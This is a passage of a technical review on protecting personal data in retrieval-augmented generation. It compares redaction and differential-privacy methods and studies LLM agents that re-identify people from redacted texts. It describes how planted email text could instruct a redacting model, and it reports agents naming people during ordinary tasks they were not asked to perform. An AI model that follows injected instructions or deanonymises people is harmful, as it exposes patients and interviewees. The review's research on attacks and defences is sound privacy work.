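In AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock*, the system scans documents again after redaction. It moves files with serious findings to a quarantine folder and indexes the rest.

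Changes made early in the pipeline are harder to correct. Mușetoiu found missed names and wrongly masked words in the store of the Romanian agency AFIR, and fixing them required re-embedding about 1,000 chunks in each table and later reloading all the tickets. The agency could do this because its service-desk system, which needs its own protection, still held the originals.

### Matching the question to the index

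Suppose the clinic has replaced the names in its stored passages, and a nurse asks, "What medicine does Marta Okafor take?" The patient's name helps the search only if it has the same form in the question and in the passages.

| Her name in the store | Her name in the question | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Okafor | [PERSON_17] | No passage contains the label |
| [PERSON] | Marta Okafor | No passage contains the name, so all prescriptions fit about equally well |
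| [PERSON] | [PERSON] | Every patient's prescription fits |
| [PERSON_1], with numbering restarted in each letter | [PERSON_1] | The first person in every letter fits |
| [PERSON_17] in every letter | [PERSON_17] | Her passages should fit best |
| Helen Brandt in every letter | Helen Brandt | Her passages should fit best |

The last two rows require one table of substitutes for the whole store, which software must consult for every question. The software must also recognise that "Mrs Okafor" and common misspellings refer to the same person. If it misses the name in the question, the search fails and the embedding provider receives the name.

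Numbered labels may cause trouble in search even when they match, because an embedding model may give [PERSON_17] and [PERSON_18] almost the same vector. A keyword search can tell them apart, so a clinic that uses numbered labels would benefit from combining keyword and embedding search.

Random perturbation makes matching even harder. If software perturbs the name separately in the store and in the question, with 1,000 candidate names and ε = 5, each copy stays correct with probability 12.9%, and both stay correct with probability 1.7%. Reusing one random replacement everywhere would solve this, but the replacement would then work as a pseudonym.

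Questions need to be generalised by the same rules as the text they ask about. For example, "the 41-year-old transplant patient" in a question should become "the transplant patient in her forties", which may fit several people.

Questions and passages need matching treatment for more than just names. Romanian users often leave out accents, so Mușetoiu's system strips them from both questions and passages before embedding. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) applies the same principle to vectors. A cloud provider can compare an encrypted question with encrypted index entries only because both have gone through the same encryption scheme.

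Mușetoiu also shows that an embedding model can learn to match unaltered questions with altered passages. He trained one on 4,835 pairs, each made up of a user's own description of a problem and the masked ticket that resolved it. Recall@10 on 300 other descriptions rose from 0.663 to 0.850. The model also learned much else about the tickets, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from learning to handle the masking. The training couldn't help with the name question, since it can't reveal which `<nume>` (Romanian for "name") is Marta Okafor.

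Some of the search losses described in the previous section may come from such mismatches. Zhu and colleagues used the same questions to search the original and altered stores, so a name in a question might have been missing from the redacted emails.

### On the retrieved passages

If software alters passages after the search, the index can stay intact, so a question that includes a name still finds the right letter. This protects identifiers from the model provider and the person asking, but the embedding and storage providers still hold the original text.

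Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, have a separate language model redact the retrieved passages before the answering model receives them. They give two reasons for redacting after retrieval. Redaction takes a lot of computation, and if a clinic redacted everything in advance and then changed its privacy rules, the work on passages nobody had asked about would be wasted. Some rules also apply only to a combination of passages, such as the two letters that together connect Marta Okafor with the transplant.

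The redacting model never receives the user's question, so an attacker can't use the question to tell it to ignore its rules. The answering model does receive the question, but the passages it gets have already been redacted. Al Masoud and colleagues draw a general principle from this, that a prompt shouldn't contain both unfiltered documents and unfiltered user input if an untrusted person will see its output directly. They report privacy scores up to 58% better than those of existing approaches.

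Their way of choosing rules could leave gaps, though. The operator writes rules in ordinary language, such as one about patients' names, and software attaches each rule to the $N$ passages most similar to it. If a clinic has 10,000 letters and $N$ is 100, the software attaches the rule about names to only 100 passages. The rule covers another passage only if the search returns that passage together with one of the 100. Al Masoud and colleagues also assume that only trusted people can add documents. A clinic that indexes emails from patients would break that assumption, because an email could contain instructions to the redacting model.

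Waiting for the question also lets software keep the details that the answer needs. *PII-Bench* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o on 200 descriptions of people. Masking only the personal details irrelevant to the question, instead of all of them, raised the utility score from 0.52 to 0.89 but lowered the share of details protected from 1.00 to 0.83. For the name question, such a system would hide Marta Okafor's age, town and job but send her name to the model provider.

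### On the finished answer

Altering the answer protects only against the person asking, and sometimes it fails to do that. If a stranger asks what medicine Marta Okafor takes and the filter removes her name from "Marta Okafor takes amlodipine", the stranger still learns what she takes. To prevent that, the filter would have to compare the answer with the question or hide the medicine.

Copies of the answer can also remain unfiltered. A log that the system writes before filtering keeps the original answer. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) warn that logs, conversation histories and cached answers can expose private details later. AWS also notes in its documentation that its own filter doesn't mask a customer's email address if a model passes it to a tool that writes a file.

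Checking answers is still a good way to find earlier mistakes. Mușetoiu's test software looks for staff members' full names in every answer. Since the store should contain none, any name it finds points to a masking error. The software can find only names on its list.

### An experiment with two of the four points

The review by Bodea and colleagues concludes that changing the text early can harm the search and the answers, while changing it later preserves more but leaves the text exposed for longer. They found no experiments that combined protections at several points. Three of the same researchers, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), then compared two points in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, altering either the documents before indexing or the answers afterwards.

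One study tested six methods on 800 documents: 300 BBC News articles, 300 Enron emails and 200 European Court of Human Rights cases. Three of the methods used Presidio to detect personal details, then deleted them or replaced them with either type labels or synthetic substitutes written by GPT-3.5. The other three were 1-Diffractor, DP-Prompt and DP-MLM, each tested with three privacy budgets.

Bodea and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to summarise each document and list the private details in it. They compared each summary with the one from the unaltered document, using ROUGE-L and the cosine similarity of their embeddings. GPT-4o mini also compared the list with the original document and scored leakage from 0 to 100. In the table, "before" means that software altered the documents, and "after" means that it altered the answers.

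| Method | BBC ROUGE-L, before | BBC ROUGE-L, after | BBC leakage, before | BBC leakage, after | Court leakage, before | Court leakage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.93 | 8 | 23 | 40 | 57 |
| Type labels | 0.46 | 0.89 | 36 | 29 | 59 | 67 |
| Synthetic substitutes | 0.38 | 0.61 | 14 | 11 | 34 | 26 |
| 1-Diffractor, ε = 1 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 44 | 41 | 71 | 78 |
| 1-Diffractor, ε = 3 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 48 | 53 | 83 | 89 |
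| DP-Prompt, ε = 150 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 9 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 250 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 31 | 29 | 60 | 53 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 25 | 28 | 23 | 35 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 100 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 29 | 34 | 26 | 41 |

On BBC News, every method scored higher on ROUGE-L when it altered the answers. On all three collections, altering the answers increased leakage with deletion but reduced it with synthetic substitutes. On the Enron emails, leakage rose from 31 to 38 with deletion and fell from 30 to 18 with substitutes.

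Bodea and colleagues write that the entity-based methods generally protected the court cases worse than the differentially private ones. This is true of most of the differentially private methods, but 1-Diffractor leaked the most. DP-MLM leaked less than deletion and labels at either point in the pipeline, though after answering it leaked more than synthetic substitutes. DP-Prompt leaked least at ε = 150, but its altered answers had a ROUGE-L of 0.08, so little of the summary was left. Presidio may also have had an advantage on the other two collections, because the researchers chose articles and emails in which it had found many personal details.

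The effects are easier to see in one Enron email, whose writer is about to travel to Kazakhstan to complete an adoption. When software deleted the identifying details before indexing, the summary kept the adoption, the overnight train and the court date. When type labels replaced these details, Presidio mistook the town of Taraz for a person, and the summary said the traveller was taking a train "to a different person". 1-Diffractor at ε = 1 left the sender's email address in the text but moved part of the trip from Moscow to Ukraine and from December to September. DP-MLM at ε = 50 added a ferry to Istanbul. With DP-Prompt at ε = 150, the summary was about a product launch.

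### What the scores measured

Much of deletion's rise in ROUGE-L, from 0.47 to 0.93, probably comes from how the test compares texts. When software alters the document, GPT-4o mini writes a new summary, which may use different words for the same content. When software deletes words from a finished summary, the rest stays identical. Deleting 13 words from a 100-word summary gives a ROUGE-L of $2 \times 87/(87+100) = 0.93$, whether or not those words mattered. On BBC News, the cosine similarity for deletion was 0.80 both before and after answering, and for type labels it was slightly lower after answering (0.73 against 0.78).

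ROUGE-L also misses damage to fluency. Bodea and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. For DP-MLM at ε = 50 on BBC News, perplexity was 37 when the documents were altered and 644 when the answers were altered. GPT-4o mini can write a fluent summary of a garbled article, though not necessarily a correct one, but when DP-MLM garbles the answer itself, no later step restores its fluency.

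The experiment didn't test retrieval, because a filter selected the right document for each request and the two passages the system retrieved were enough to cover any document. The mismatch between "Marta Okafor" and [PERSON_17] therefore could not arise. A summary can also be good without a name or date that a specific question needs, so the utility scores are weak evidence of how well the system would answer the name and interval questions.

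The judge that scored leakage was told to include placeholders among the private details in an answer. This may explain much of the gap on BBC News, where type labels scored 36 and deletion scored 8. Both methods hide the same words, although a label also reveals that a person or place was there.

The instructions also define leakage as the share of private details in the answer that come from the original, not the share of original details that the answer reveals. An answer with two real names and no others scores 100 for names, while one with the same two names and eight invented ones scores 20. This may make synthetic substitutes appear to leak less than they do. GPT-3.5 may also have replaced some details that Presidio had missed, since its prompt allowed that.

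### Recomputing the trade-off

To combine privacy and utility, Bodea and colleagues use the ratio

$$TO = \frac{1-\text{leakage}/100}{1-\frac{1}{2}(\text{ROUGE-L}+\text{cosine similarity})}.$$

They state that a positive value means the privacy gains outweigh the utility losses. But the ratio is positive whenever leakage is below 100 and the summary has changed at all. If the numerator and denominator are comparable, the break-even point is 1. On the court cases, 1-Diffractor's ratios were below that, at 0.63 to 0.83, when it altered the documents.

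The highest ratio in the study is 13.43, for 1-Diffractor at ε = 3 on BBC News answers. Its leakage was 53, its ROUGE-L 0.96 and its cosine similarity 0.97, so

$$TO = \frac{1-0.53}{1-0.965} = \frac{0.47}{0.035} = 13.43.$$

The ratio is high because the method changed so little that the denominator is close to zero. For an unaltered summary, the denominator would be exactly zero and the ratio undefined. With a denominator this small, rounding also matters. The two utility scores are given to two decimals, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 11.8 to 15.7.

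Deletion after answering leaked less than half as much as 1-Diffractor, 23 against 53, but its ratio of privacy score to utility loss is lower, at only 5.70. Subtracting the utility loss from the privacy score instead of dividing by it puts deletion ahead, 0.64 to 0.44. Three of the printed ratios for altered BBC answers also don't match the formula. For example, the ratio for DP-Prompt at ε = 250 should be 2.73, not 1.61.

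## Re-identifying people from the details that remain

Evaluators often score a de-identification tool by counting the names, places and numbers that it left in the text. Suppose software finds every one of these in the Okafor sentence:

> [PERSON], [AGE], who runs the only dialysis unit in [PLACE], had a kidney transplant on [DATE] and started amlodipine 5 mg on [DATE].

The count of remaining identifiers is zero, but the letter still gives the person's job. A reader who knows that the letter came from Harrow Bay can identify the person from the unit's staff page. If the reader knows only which coast it came from, there are 30 unit managers to consider, but a news item about one manager's transplant would almost certainly identify the person.

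The count can also overstate the risk. If software removed everything about the patient except their age, 41, the tool would count one leak, although 250 people in Harrow Bay are that age.

### Guessing a detail, finding a record, naming a person

An attacker can gain something from an altered text without learning whom it concerns, so it matters which kind of success a test measures.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gets | Example with the masked sentence |
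|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | The altered text | A hidden or unstated detail | [PLACE] is probably Harrow Bay |
| Linkage | Facts about a known person, and the altered store | That person's record | A colleague who knows about the transplant finds the letter and learns about the amlodipine |
| Naming | The altered text and other sources | The person's name | A stranger works out that the patient is Marta Okafor |

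Staab and colleagues' rewriting tests, for example, measured attribute inference. A correct guess that a writer is a married teacher still leaves thousands of candidates. Naming requires an attacker to collect clues, narrow the candidates and find evidence for one of them. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, write this as

$$\Pi(D_{\text{anon}}, D_{\text{aux}}) = (\hat{\imath}, \mathcal{E}),$$

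where $D_{\text{anon}}$ is the altered text, $D_{\text{aux}}$ is whatever else the attacker has or can look up, $\hat{\imath}$ is the person named and $\mathcal{E}$ is the supporting evidence.

An attacker's other sources can matter more than the redacted text. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, had a 4-billion-parameter model guess the masked details in 127 court rulings. The model recovered 15.3% of them exactly when it had general background material, such as legal reports and case summaries, and 57.2% when the background material included the original rulings. For direct identifiers, the share recovered rose from 6.6% to 81.5%.

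### Finding a record from three known facts

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker who already knows a little about someone could find that person's altered record. The researchers split each original record into single claims and gave the attacker three of them, chosen at random and reworded. A search model matched each claim against the altered records, and the attacker picked the record with the most matches. A language model then compared that record with the person's original, claim by claim, and scored how much information was missing.

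If $x_i$ is an original record, $\tilde{x}_i$ the three known claims, $L$ the search, $D'$ the altered collection and $\mu$ the difference in meaning, from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{privacy} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \mu\big(x_i,\, L(\tilde{x}_i, D')\big).$$

A score of 0 means the attacker recovers everything in the record. The medical test used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, each with a patient description. To measure utility, Xin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the questions from the altered descriptions.

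| Treatment of the patient description | Correct answers | Privacy score | Right record found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0.15 | 92% |
| Microsoft's Azure detector | 67% | 0.26 | 79% |
| One sanitising pass, then a paraphrase | 67% | 0.33 | 70% |
| Generalising detected personal disclosures | 62% | 0.55 | 55% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop, three rounds | 62% | 0.53 | 54% |
| New records from a model trained on the originals | 61% | 0.52 | Not given |
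| The same with differential privacy, ε = 1,024 | 42% | 0.90 | Not given |
| The same with differential privacy, ε = 3 | 41% | 0.92 | Not given |
| Description removed | 44% | Not given | Not given |

The paper's best-known finding, that 74% of the information was still available after a commercial tool removed personal details, comes from Azure's score of 0.26. The detector removes names, addresses and dates but leaves the history of the illness, the patient's habits and the test results.

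The attacker doesn't learn all of the 74% from the altered text, because the three claims they already know reveal about 20% of an average record. Much of the rest is the medical content that lets a model answer the questions, which a clinic would want to keep. The last column is stronger evidence against the tool, because Azure lowered the attacker's chance of finding the right record only from 92% to 79%, and someone who finds the record also gets the medical content.

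The model got 44% of the questions right with no description, so only the 25 points between 44% and 69% depend on the patient's details. It kept 23 of those points with Azure and 18 with the loop. It scored lower with the differentially private records than with no description. A GPT-2 model trained with added noise wrote these records, and in one of them the patient's examination "reveals no abnormalities" but then finds tenderness throughout the back and limbs.

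A privacy score based on shared words would have missed most of the problem. When Xin and colleagues used ROUGE-L both to find the records and to compare them, the untouched originals scored 0.71 for privacy, almost the same as Azure's versions at 0.73. Word matching often failed to find the right record because the attacker's facts were reworded.

The attacker's success also depends on which facts they know. The first claims in a record usually give the age, sex and main complaint, and the last are often laboratory results. After the loop, the attacker found the right record in 39% of cases from the first three claims and 64% from the last three. With Azure the figures were 62% and 82%. Software is better at blurring the details that people usually think of as personal, so somebody who has seen a few of Marta Okafor's test results could find her record in a clinic's store more easily than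 somebody who knows her age and sex.

### Matching phrases with the original documents

An attacker who has some of the original wording can match an altered letter to its original with an ordinary text search. The phrase "runs the only dialysis unit" links the two if it survives in the altered letter and occurs in only one of the clinic's originals. A member of staff could do this, as could an insurer that received copies.

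Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, count a link as successful if a phrase or combination of phrases from the altered text occurs in fewer than $k$ original documents. With $k = 2$, the phrase or combination must occur in exactly one. Their defence indexes every phrase of up to eight words in the originals and uses the index to find phrases in the altered text that are too rare. A small language model rewords those phrases, and the software checks again until no rare phrases are left or the model can't find another wording.

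They tested this on 252 of 13,759 European court cases and 250 of 100,000 Wikipedia biographies. Presidio had already redacted the texts. The table gives the share of identifying phrases that remained after rewriting.

| Rewriting method | Court cases, single phrases | Court cases, up to three combined | Biographies, single phrases | Biographies, up to three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no list of phrases | 59.7% | 69.5% | 48.5% | 55.3% |
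| Synonyms and simple rules | 34.8% | 61.5% | 25.6% | 35.5% |
| Language model, list of rare single phrases | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1.0% | 34.6% |
| Language model, list including combinations | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A general instruction to rewrite leaves about half or more of the identifying phrases in place, even after several passes. Rewording the rare single phrases removes those but leaves many combinations that can identify someone, as an age and a town can together. The full defence took about 53 seconds per document on one graphics card. It preserved the meaning of the court cases well, with a similarity of 0.96 to the original text, but the similarity was only 0.73 for the biographies because many of their rare phrases were names or specific terms with no good substitute.

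The defence doesn't stop an attacker who compares meanings. Lison and Anderson found that a rewritten text's embedding was still closer to its own original than to any other in the vast majority of cases. In the court collection, this changed only when they deleted about half the words. They consider this attack less pressing because it requires the full original documents. That is less reassuring given that Xin and colleagues' attacker also searched by meaning and found most of Azure's records with only three reworded facts.

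### Naming people with a web search

Identifying strangers from their data used to take specialists a lot of work. In the best-known case, researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews, using an algorithm they had designed for the task. Ko and colleagues gave language models a version of this task with only general instructions. The model received a few of one person's ratings, with some scores and dates altered, and had to pick that person out of 1,000. With just two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the specialised algorithm, while Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%. With four or more ratings, both models were right more than 93% of the time.

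The researchers also gave a Gemini model with web search 40 search histories from the logs AOL published in 2006. They had first removed histories in which people identified themselves. The model named ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. A specialised job, local institutions and leisure interests together fitted only one person, though none of these clues was enough alone.

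An agent may also name people when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues built test cases in which one source had no names and a second overlapped with it. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when its task was ordinary analysis, and GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when asked to identify someone. Instructing the agents to protect privacy reduced the problem but also made them worse at their tasks. A clinic's chatbot has the same two kinds of source if it can search both redacted letters and a staff directory.

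*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a search agent could name the writers of online posts. The test covered 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. It named 226 of the users correctly (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent also named 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had released in partly redacted form, and gave two names that appeared to be wrong.

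In a larger experiment without web search, they matched Hacker News accounts against a fixed collection of LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99% of the matches were right, their system found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for a version of the Netflix method.

Everyone the system looked for in that experiment had a profile in the collection. Lermen and colleagues accept that this kind of test may overstate how many people an attacker would find, but expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real attacks. Even if it does, a smaller share of the names would be correct when few of the people sought have a profile. The system named the wrong person for about 0.46% of the people it looked for ($0.451/99$). If only one person in a hundred had a profile, it would correctly identify about 0.45% of the people and misidentify about as many, so about half its answers would be false.

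### Fifty-three interviews and three attackers

Li and colleagues, who designed AURA, made the most direct comparison of how well the methods prevent people from being named. They used 53 of the interviews Anthropic had released, in which people describe how they use AI at work. Three models with web search, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, tried to name each interviewee from the altered transcript. An attempt succeeded if any of the candidates the model returned was the right person, which favours the attacker.

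The utility measure uses 340 facts about who the interviewees were and 732 about how they used AI, paired within each interview. One pair might be "health services researcher" and "delegates tasks that are easy to check". A pair counts as kept only if another model can still recover both facts. The dose question also depends on a pair of facts, the dose and the transplant.

| Method | Named by GPT-5.1 | Named by GPT-5.4-mini | Named by Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs of facts kept |
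|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the loop's eight attributes (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, adaptive list (GPT-4.1) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, adaptive list (Qwen3.5-27B) | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
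| AURA, adaptive list (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 51.2% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

Presidio kept nearly all the content, but between half and three quarters of the people could still be named, depending on which model made the attempt. GPT-5.1 identified 26 people and GPT-5.4-mini identified 40 from the same texts, so a test with GPT-5.1 alone would have understated the risk.

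The loop kept 95.9% of the facts about how people used AI but only 67.4% of the facts about who they were. A pair needs both kinds of fact, so the loop kept about two thirds of the pairs. Rewriting loses more of the personal background because that background contains many of the identifying clues.

AURA's gain in privacy seems to come mainly from its longer list of things to hide. When GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, adding details specific to each transcript to the eight standard attributes reduced the number of people named from 8–14 to 0–6, and the share of pairs kept hardly changed. At ε = 50 and above, DP-MLM kept fewer pairs than any version of AURA, and for two of the three attackers it left at least as many people exposed as the AURA versions with an adaptive list. At ε = 10, DP-MLM exposed no one because its output was unreadable.

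Small differences in the table could be due to chance. With 53 interviews, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 6.7%, and a result of seven with anything from about 5% to 25%. The 5.6-point utility gap between the loop and AURA with GPT-4.1 and the adaptive list could also be due to chance, though this is a little less likely for the gaps with the two Qwen versions.

### Why the longer prompt protected less

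The minimal prompt asked a model to remove sensitive information so that nobody could re-identify the interviewee, and to keep the insight. The detailed prompt listed what to replace, including names, organisations, tools and revealing combinations of role, place and time. All three attackers named about twice as many people from text rewritten with the detailed prompt as from text rewritten with the minimal one.

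Most of the detailed prompt tells the model to limit its changes by rewriting only the parts that could reveal the person, making small local edits, and leaving the rest of the transcript as intact as possible. A model that follows this closely will replace the employer's name but keep the account of the project, which a search agent can look up. Li and colleagues see this as the usual conflict between privacy and utility, which the model has to resolve in a single pass.

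The minimal prompt may also have protected people partly by introducing errors, since a false employer or project would mislead a search agent. Volunteers compared 16 passages from each baseline with the originals and judged that half of the minimal prompt's rewrites contained false information, compared with 31% for the detailed prompt, 19% for the loop and, in a larger sample, 13% for AURA. The baseline samples are small. Even if such errors do protect people, a clinic couldn't accept them in a patient's letter.

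### Masked interviews and false details

Li and colleagues could compare the attackers' answers only with identities that experts had worked out, because no interviewee had confirmed their identity. Wen and Li (2026) avoided this problem in *AGENTDOXX* by collecting public information about 822 people who had identified themselves when answering questions on a Reddit forum. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an invented interview for each person, including some of the facts but no direct identifiers. Thirty people who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49% of the time.

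The five best of 15 attacking set-ups named 47.0–48.3% of the 822 people. Three open models named 15–28% without web search, from what they had learned in training. Attackers can also judge which answers to trust from the model's own confidence ratings. For the six strongest set-ups with search, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised the share of correct names from 18–45% to 89–97%.

To test defences, Wen and Li ran 12 set-ups on altered versions of 143 of the transcripts that at least one set-up had solved.

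| Treatment | Characters changed | Average share named | Share named by the best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Redacting phrases that a trained model marks as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing true attributes with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Wen and Li report that after masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the transcripts. Kimi K3, the best single model, also scored 85.3%. The two figures can be equal only if no other model identified anyone Kimi K3 missed, so the combined figure may be an underestimate. Presidio had so little effect because the identifying clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role described alongside a project and a time period.

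The model in the fourth row, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, learned from records of earlier attacks which phrases had led attackers to a name. It marked phrases to redact, and redacting only those protected people much better than masking named entities did, though the best attacker still named more than half of them.

False attributes lowered the average most, but they stopped every attacker on only 44 of the 143 transcripts. In some cases a true detail remained elsewhere in the interview. Some of the long-reasoning models also detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept the right candidate.

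A false detail can also point to someone else. If the clinic's software changed the location of the only dialysis unit in the text from Harrow Bay to Pell Sands, where a different person runs the only unit, a reader could conclude that this other manager had a kidney transplant. Wen and Li warn that a defence that redirects attackers to an unrelated person shifts the harm to that person. When an attacker had found the right name but gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

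They also tried instructing the attacking models not to identify anybody. The average share named fell to 21.6%, the lowest of all, but in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found it in its searches. Such an instruction might help a clinic control its own chatbot, but an outsider with a stolen copy of the store would leave it out.

### Whom the tests included

These rates describe people who were unusually easy to identify. Li and colleagues ran an attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and kept only the 53 in which it found a verifiable identity. After Presidio's masking, GPT-5.4-mini named 40 of these people, which is 75% of the 53 but 3.2% of the whole collection. The true share of the collection could be somewhat higher, because a different attacker might also name some of the other 1,197 people.

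Wen and Li searched the same 1,250 interviews with a stricter rule, accepting a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. They named 43 people, or 3.4%. Their first pass had produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of these identified Anthropic's published dataset rather than a person.

The subjects of AgentDoxx had all put their identities on the internet and had at least one public page that described them. The people in the 143 transcripts used to test defences were even easier to identify. The best set-ups named 97% of them, compared with about 48% of all 822 subjects. Wen and Li caution against treating their numbers as estimates for the general population. Even among these subjects, a set-up on average confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors, whose work is easy to look up, but only 6% of the actors, who share their credits with large casts.

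This selection affects comparisons between methods less, because every method was tested on the same transcripts. But it makes the rates a poor guide to the risk for a clinic's patients, most of whom probably have less about them online than a professor or a journalist. The search agents, however, had only public sources, whereas a neighbour or colleague may already know about the transplant. Xin and colleagues' test, in which three facts are already known, comes closer to that situation.

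Even if only 3% of patients in a stolen store of 10,000 were identifiable, that would be 300 people. At Lermen and colleagues' cost of $1 to $4 per attempt, trying all 10,000 would cost $10,000 to $40,000, and the models' own confidence ratings would help the thief pick out the 300.
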